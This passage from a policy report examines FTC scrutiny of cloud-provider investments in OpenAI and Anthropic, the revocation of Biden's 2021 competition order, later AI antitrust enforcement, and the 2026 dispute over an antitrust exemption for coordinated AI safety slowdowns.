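At least one partnership let the provider's executives advise the developer, and at least one gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft held an observer's seat on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for over three years. All three providers build their own AI models, so a provider with influence over a developer could steer it away from competing products. Staff found that these rights, and how the companies used them, varied considerably between deals.

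OpenAI named Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider in 2019. When a developer that large can buy from only one provider, the others lose a customer that might have justified new data centers, and smaller developers may then find less computing for sale. A parity clause in at least one partnership required the developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good as those it sold directly, so it could not release a new model to its own customers first. This protects customers who buy through the cloud, but it also removes one of the developer's best ways to persuade them to buy directly.

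Such clauses add to a developer's switching costs, the contractual and technical costs of moving to another provider. OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and its public code suggests it was still moving 17 months later. Switching is even harder for developers that use AI chips designed by Amazon or Google. Customers can use these chips only through the designer's cloud, so a developer that has written its software for them must rewrite some of it to leave.

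Some developers received computing discounts much larger than certain advertised ones, such as Google's offer of about 56 percent off some AI chips for a three-year commitment. But staff did not study the discounts that other large customers negotiate in private, so they could not show that the partners got special treatment. Discounts help the developers that receive them but may harm everyone else when chips are scarce, as they were in 2023. One provider complained internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were "driving hoarding behavior". According to another document from that year, a provider could not serve a growing number of startups that needed chips for short periods.

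Little of what the findings showed about sensitive information had been public. Providers received details of their partners' models and methods, and in at least one case weekly revenue trends. Engineers from one company worked inside the other, and one respondent described them as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. At least one provider planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Another called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball" for AI's computing needs. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had said publicly in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the people, computing and rights to continue the work itself.

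This concern resembles the White House's 2021 complaint about marketplace owners that copy their sellers. The cloud providers also run platforms where businesses choose among many companies' models, and they can see which models sell. A developer that expects its partner to copy its work has less reason to invest in that work. But a provider would struggle to design chips for a developer without knowing how the developer's models work.

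### The circular spending figures

The partnerships required the developers to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. Staff called this circular spending because the money returns to the investor as revenue. They collected the following public figures.

| Partnership | Investment | Developer's cloud commitment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
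| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, before any commitment tied to the latest $4 billion invested |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic in two equal installments. Anthropic reportedly promised to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, which equals the first installment and half of the total. The share is higher if the second installment also came with a spending commitment. Anthropic committed to spend at least $450 million more with Google than Google had invested in it, for a total of about 118 percent of the investment.

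Cloud providers have to pay for chips, buildings and electricity out of their revenue, so Google's cloud revenue does not show that it got its money back and kept the shares for free. If Amazon keeps 30 cents of every dollar that Anthropic spends, supplying $4 billion of computing costs Amazon $2.8 billion, which is in effect the cost of its first $4 billion stake. If Amazon sells the computing at cost, the stake has cost the full $4 billion, paid in computing instead of cash. The actual margins are not public. The totals also combine payments made at different times, and a developer may meet its commitment with money from customers or other investors.

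The figures don't show harm to competition either. Anthropic would have had to buy computing from someone, and a commitment hurts rival providers only if it takes away business they could otherwise have won. Circular spending does lower the investor's risk. One provider reasoned in an internal document that if its partner ran out of money, the provider could resell the equipment's capacity or use it itself. An investor without data centers lacks this protection, which may help explain why cloud service providers were by far the largest source of money and computing for these two developers.

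One provider had said publicly that separate teams handled its investment and its cloud contract. The documents suggest that several of the companies saw the investments and cloud contracts as linked, and one provider listed the cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership.

### The case for the deals, and the commissioners' views

The best argument for the partnerships is that models are so expensive to build. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion and that the cost would reach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. At least one company in the study believed that only a few developers could keep up, and that partnerships were an important way for them to get enough computing power. The providers also brought engineers and access to large business customers. Without such deals, OpenAI and Anthropic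 might have grown more slowly or sold themselves outright, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google would then have faced fewer independent competitors. FTC staff accepted that a partnership can be better for competition than a merger.

In *FTC Investigates AI Collusion*, Paul Steidler of the Lexington Institute, a think tank, argued that the FTC had "found nothing" and that competition in AI was plainly healthy. As evidence he cited $178 billion of venture funding for American companies in 2024, but that total covers startups of every kind, not just AI. He also treated the study as clearing the companies, though FTC staff had not gathered the evidence to determine whether anyone had broken the law.

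All five commissioners voted to let staff publish the report, according to the FTC. The two Republicans objected to section 5, which described how the deals might limit access to computing and talent, raise switching costs and expose sensitive information. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) called the section speculation and advised readers to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism". He thought a quick study of three deals could not support broad conclusions about the industry. But he wrote that AI might be the greatest challenge yet to the dominance of the largest technology companies, and that the FTC had to make sure those companies did not blunt that challenge by controlling AI developers.

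Ferguson was right that section 5 contains no proof of harm. But the section is more useful than he acknowledged, because its account of switching costs rests partly on known contract terms and on chips that work only in one company's cloud.

Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared his objections and added a concern about speech. She suggested that a future inquiry might examine whether contracts between these companies include terms meant to restrict what consumers can say or see. Lawyers at Squire Patton Boggs, in *FTC report on AI sector illuminates future enforcement*, took the two statements as a sign that scrutiny of the sector would continue under Trump.

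### Whether the 2021 order caused the scrutiny

*Promoting Competition in the American Economy*, Biden's 2021 executive order, listed the acquisition of young competitors and the accumulation of data among the problems antitrust law should address. An AI partnership can raise both, and this is the simplest evidence that White House policy influenced the FTC's study of these partnerships. But the FTC did not need the president's permission to study a market, and the order gave it no task on AI or the cloud.

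The people involved provide a stronger link. Khan, who shared Wu's view of antitrust, launched the study. Her appointment could not have resulted from the order, because Biden made her chair on June 15, 2021, more than three weeks before he signed it, but both were part of the plan Wu described. Hannah Garden-Monheit moved from the Competition Council to the FTC after the cloud inquiry had begun. She could have influenced the later study, but the FTC staff's published acknowledgments do not list her among those who led or contributed to it.

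Executive Order 14110 is a more plausible influence on the January 2024 study, since it named computing power and cloud storage and came only three months earlier. It cannot explain the cloud inquiry, which preceded it. The FTC may even have influenced the White House. In May 2023, Khan wrote in the *New York Times* that a handful of companies controlled the cloud services, computing power and data that AI startups need, and could use them to shut out rivals. Biden's order contained much the same warning five months later.

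Section 4(d) of the 2021 order barred the council from discussing enforcement, including the 2024 division of investigations. The council could still discuss a 6(b) study, which is not an enforcement action, so the ban is a smaller flaw in the order than it might seem. There is no public evidence that the council discussed one, and its last reported meetings dealt mainly with fees and prices.

The FTC's history is harder to reconcile with the idea that the order was necessary. In February 2020, under Joe Simons, a Trump-appointed chair, the agency used section 6(b) to study acquisitions that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft had not been required to report. It found 616 of them over a decade and published the results in September 2021. In 2024 the agency sent section 6(b) orders to three of those five companies again, this time to study another kind of deal that might escape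 merger review.

Foreign regulators also acted without any order from Biden, so the deals themselves probably prompted scrutiny both there and in the United States. Britain's competition authority asked for comments on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, before the FTC sent its orders. The European Commission announced in January 2024 that it was looking into such deals, and the French authority followed in February. FTC staff compared their cloud computing inquiry to others in Britain, France, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea.

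The staff report on AI partnerships cites Executive Order 14110 once, for a definition of generative AI. Its published text, which the FTC partly redacted, does not cite the 2021 order, and the 2023 request for comments does not mention that order either. These omissions are weak evidence that the order had no influence, because an independent agency has good reason to rely on its own statute rather than a president's wishes.

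Critics have nevertheless linked the order to the FTC's conduct. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Assessing the Impact of the Neo Brandeisian Movement*, the white paper in which Heather called the order a manifesto, traced both to the same group of people. After Trump revoked the order, the FTC said it had supplied the "flawed philosophical underpinning" of Biden officials' hostility to mergers. The Chamber's account fits the dates better because it does not depend on the order having influenced the FTC. Khan would very likely have examined the AI partnerships without the order. It may have made that easier by giving her public support from the president, but nobody has produced a document or a witness to show that it changed what the FTC did about AI.

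## Revocation and AI competition policy since 2025

### Executive Order 14337

President Trump revoked Biden's 2021 order on August 13, 2025, by signing *Executive Order 14337* (2025), whose operative section is one sentence long. The revocation removed the Competition Council's legal basis, but the council had probably stopped working long before. Its last reported meeting was in March 2024.

Under section 2, Trump's revocation does not affect any authority that Congress has given to an agency, so the FTC may still do everything Biden had encouraged it to do. The revocation also did not cancel rules that agencies had already adopted, such as the one on hearing aids. *Takeaways From President Trump's Revocation of Biden-Era Executive Order on Competition*, a client note from the law firm Foley, says the antitrust agencies had kept the 2023 merger guidelines. They had become more accommodating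 in other ways, clearing uncontroversial mergers early and settling cases they might once have taken to court.

Ferguson, the FTC chair, welcomed the end of "top-down competition regulations". Gail Slater, then head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, called Biden's approach "overly prescriptive and burdensome". Crews (2025) of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, in *Trump revokes Biden's bogus competition order, but it's only a start*, welcomed the revocation but thought it didn't go far enough. He pointed out that the agencies still had their powers, so the next progressive administration could revive Biden's approach and would probably take it further. He is right about the law, since any president can create another council by executive order.

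*A Setback for Digital Fairness*, by the consumer group Public Knowledge, argued that agencies had lost the policy that let them work together. The group expected the government to settle with large technology companies instead of seeking to restructure them. As a warning, it cited the merger of Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Juniper Networks, which the Justice Department allowed in a settlement despite objections from career staff. The department dismissed several officials in the dispute, including Roger Alford, who then accused lobbyists of improperly influencing its decisions.

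That dispute began before the revocation, and the council could not have discussed the case anyway, so the dispute is better evidence of political control over the Justice Department than of what the 2021 order had achieved. That control seems to have tightened. Slater has since left, and in mid-2026 Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward took direct charge of the division without any formal announcement, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*. Public Knowledge asked Congress for an oversight hearing and stronger antitrust laws, but not for a new council.

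### The NEC's remaining role

The NEC still has a role in competition policy, and on paper it has more power over independent agencies than it did under Biden. Trump's Executive Order 14215, issued in February 2025, required the heads of these agencies to "regularly consult with and coordinate policies and priorities" with the NEC director and two other White House officials. Biden had only invited the FTC chair to meetings and encouraged the chair to consider certain rules. The 2021 complaint that the White House was eroding the agencies' independence therefore applies more strongly to Trump's order.

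Trump also had his own competition program, aimed at government rules. In *Executive Order 14267*, signed in April 2025, he told agencies to find regulations that keep new companies out of markets. According to Digital Policy Alert, the FTC chair had ten days to ask the public for examples and later had to consult the attorney general and the president's assistant for economic policy, a title the NEC director usually holds. Biden's order had contained a similar instruction. However, the NEC no longer has the council, which held regular meetings and received reports from cabinet departments.

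On December 6, 2025, Trump issued a narrower order on price fixing in the food supply chain. He told the Justice Department and the FTC to set up task forces to investigate food companies and consider lawsuits or new regulations. Biden's 2021 order had also covered meat and farming, but it relied mainly on Agriculture Department rules and kept enforcement off the council's agenda. Trump directed the two antitrust agencies at one industry, a month after he had publicly called for an investigation of meatpackers and the Justice Department had opened one. This comes closer than Biden's order to the danger Wu described in 2023, that presidents would use antitrust threats for political gain.

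### AI and cloud enforcement

Khan opened an investigation of Microsoft in her last months at the FTC, and Ferguson has continued it. The FTC sent the company a demand for information in late 2024. According to Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026), most of the questions were about software licenses and about a third were about AI. Some of the AI questions reflected a suspicion that Microsoft had canceled its own AI projects after investing in OpenAI, which would have removed a potential competitor.

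In early 2026 the FTC sent demands to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors. It wanted evidence that Microsoft makes Windows and Office harder to use on other companies' clouds, and it asked how Microsoft bundles AI and security software into those products. The complaint about other clouds concerns licensing terms that Microsoft introduced in 2019. Many commenters made a similar complaint in the FTC's 2023 cloud inquiry. Microsoft has since relaxed some terms, mainly for small European providers, and says that some products work less well on other clouds because the underlying technology differs. As of February 2026, the FTC had not decided whether to sue.

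Ferguson also inherited lawsuits against Meta and Amazon, as Fortune (2025) reported. The FTC lost the Meta case and has appealed.

Two newer inquiries concern chip suppliers. In a December 1 review of the field in *AI Antitrust*, Bologa (2026) noted reports that the FTC is investigating Arm, which licenses the basic designs for many processors. Arm has begun to compete in data center chips with companies that depend on those designs. The Justice Department is looking into Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, for $12.93 billion. The worry is that Nvidia could use the site to tie developers to its own chips and to CUDA, the software that runs on them. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open to other companies' chips and clouds.

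Nvidia is paying roughly 86 times annual revenue for Hugging Face, which brings in about $150 million a year. The price suggests that Nvidia expects the site to matter much more in future, but it does not show that Nvidia wants to suppress a rival. The deal falls below the revenue thresholds that normally trigger a merger review in the European Union. Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, wants American enforcers to act faster on such purchases. He and Frazier argue that passive merger review let social media companies buy young competitors and could allow the same in AI.

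Two judges found that Google held illegal monopolies, one in search and the other in advertising technology, but neither ordered the breakup the government sought. In September 2025 the judge in the search case declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. He barred exclusive distribution deals, including deals for Google's Gemini AI, and ordered Google to share some search data with rivals. In 2026 the judge in the advertising case also declined to order a breakup and put Google under a monitor.

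Hendrix (2026), in *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*, interviewed two specialists about the results. Barry Lynn, who runs the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, accused the judges of cowardice, although he thought the lawsuits had kept Google from making other large acquisitions. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton put more blame on the enforcers. Google told the court that separating its advertising systems was nearly impossible, even though it advertises how well its AI rewrites code, and the government lacked the engineers to disprove this. Kshirsagar's explanation is more persuasive because it identifies a gap in the evidence before the judges. The revocation cannot explain the result in the search case, since the judge had already heard the evidence on remedies that spring.

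The AI partnerships have become less exclusive since the FTC staff report, but the sums involved have grown. Days after the report came out, Microsoft allowed OpenAI to buy new computing capacity elsewhere if Microsoft had the first chance to supply it. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, when it took a stake of about 27 percent in OpenAI's new for-profit company. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, about eighteen times Microsoft's $13.75 billion investment recorded by FTC staff.

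Anthropic also spread its business among several suppliers. In October 2025 it agreed to use up to a million of Google's AI chips in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars, while Amazon remained its main partner for training models. The next month Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. A developer with several suppliers is harder for any one of them to control, which eases the FTC staff's concern about lock-in. But the three largest cloud providers now all had a financial interest in Anthropic, and circular spending had become far larger than any amount in the FTC's figures.

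### The dispute over an antitrust exemption

In 2026 antitrust law became an obstacle for AI companies that said they wanted to slow down. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, discussed an Anthropic essay on the prospect of AI that designs its own successors without human help. Anthropic raised the possibility of a pause that companies would coordinate and verify. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an intentional slowdown and an exemption from the usual ban on competitors working together. He warned that in as little as six months AI agents could be capable of shutting down the internet, according to Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

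The companies argue that a company that slows down alone loses ground without removing the danger, because its rivals carry on. An agreement to slow down together would solve this, but competitors who agree to hold back a product are limiting what customers can buy, which is the sort of conduct antitrust law exists to prevent. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argued that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even joint safety testing and the sharing of information about risks.

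A good motive may not protect the companies in court. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that a private lawsuit in September 2026 accused the four companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Public calls for a slowdown are not in themselves an agreement, so the plaintiffs will need more evidence than that.

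Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He thought the regulations would keep newcomers out and the exemption would let the established companies stop competing with each other. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the administration called this strategy "moat-digging."

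Ferguson's argument depends on combining a slowdown with regulation. If the leading companies only slowed down, outsiders would catch up, so a slowdown would protect the leaders only if regulation also held the outsiders back. His suspicion of the companies' motives is reasonable, but it does not settle whether the danger is real. Another senior American official was less dismissive and said that enforcers needed to hear more about safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

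Congress already had a more limited exemption before it. On July 23, 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would protect two kinds of cooperation:

- exchanging information or help in good faith to deal with defined risks, such as the theft of models by foreign adversaries, AI-assisted weapons and loss of human control
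- agreeing to delay or limit the development or release of AI in order to reduce those risks, after giving the Justice Department written notice

Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that safety was essentially their only purpose. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove this or if their agreement was likely to increase the risks overall.

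*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) describes the bill as a "narrowly tailored" defense against Chinese espionage and does not mention agreements to delay AI. The senators said it explicitly prohibits price fixing and dividing up markets, but in the bill's text that safeguard applies only to sharing information. Whether companies may agree to delay AI depends on the bill's purpose requirement. The Justice Department would have to keep the companies' notices secret, so the public might never learn that competitors had agreed to hold back a product. Google supported the bill, and so did Slater, who thought it well designed to limit the risk to competition.

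An amendment that Representative Bob Latta submitted in the House would give the enforcers more control by denying companies immunity if the attorney general or the FTC determined that they were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in 2026.

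Others think companies can hold safety talks without an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposed a structure for such talks. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argued that existing procedures leave companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) rejected a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. Several favored business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. One expert said that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

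Guidance would probably be enough for joint testing and shared warnings, which courts can weigh under ordinary antitrust principles. It would give less protection to an agreement to stop training models, because a letter from the Justice Department does not bind private plaintiffs. A law requiring every developer to slow down would avoid the problem, since companies would not need to agree with one another. One of the Chamber's experts preferred that kind of regulation.

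### Wu's remedies and their critics

In *The Age of Extraction*, published in November 2025, Wu argued that technology platforms began by helping other businesses and later used their position to take money and data from them. In *Is Antitrust Enough?*, a review for *The Nation*, Eby (2026) listed Wu's remedies as breaking up platforms, barring them from certain lines of business and regulating them like utilities. Applied to AI, barring platforms from certain lines of business could stop a cloud provider from selling its own models in competition with its customers. This would address Slater's concern, quoted by Bologa, that a dominant cloud provider could favor its own AI through prices, bundling or better access to computing.

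Eby accepted that such measures may be necessary but doubted that they would be enough. He thought Wu treated the platforms' power as a result of weak regulation, when it also comes from their ties to Wall Street and from Washington's dependence on them. The Google cases give his view some support, because the government won twice and still did not get a breakup. The cases are less damaging to Wu's wider program, because utility-style regulation does not require a judge to restructure a company after years of litigation. It does need Congress, where the platform bill failed in 2022.

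The case for rules set in advance starts from that weakness of lawsuits. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argued that such rules would work better than later antitrust enforcement because several layers of the AI industry are already concentrated and important parts of it are stable enough to regulate. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) drew a lesson from the Telecommunications Act of 1996, under which established companies could use their control of essential facilities to block new competitors. It advised regulating how the owners of AI behave and leaving the technical details alone, since the technology changes too fast. This fits Wu's example of the 1970s phone jack rule, which worked without regulators having to predict the modem.

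Opponents fear that strict rules would slow American AI. The Hoover Institution commentary warned that other countries will not wait while the United States debates the dominance of large technology companies. *Antitrust at a Crossroads*, from the trade group ACT, predicted that capital and talent would leave if the United States copied the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which imposes advance rules on the largest platforms. Badly designed rules could do harm, particularly to small developers that cannot afford lawyers. But the argument does not apply equally to every kind of enforcement. A ban on exclusive contracts may help new developers reach customers, and in the exemption dispute, antitrust law was the obstacle to a slowdown.
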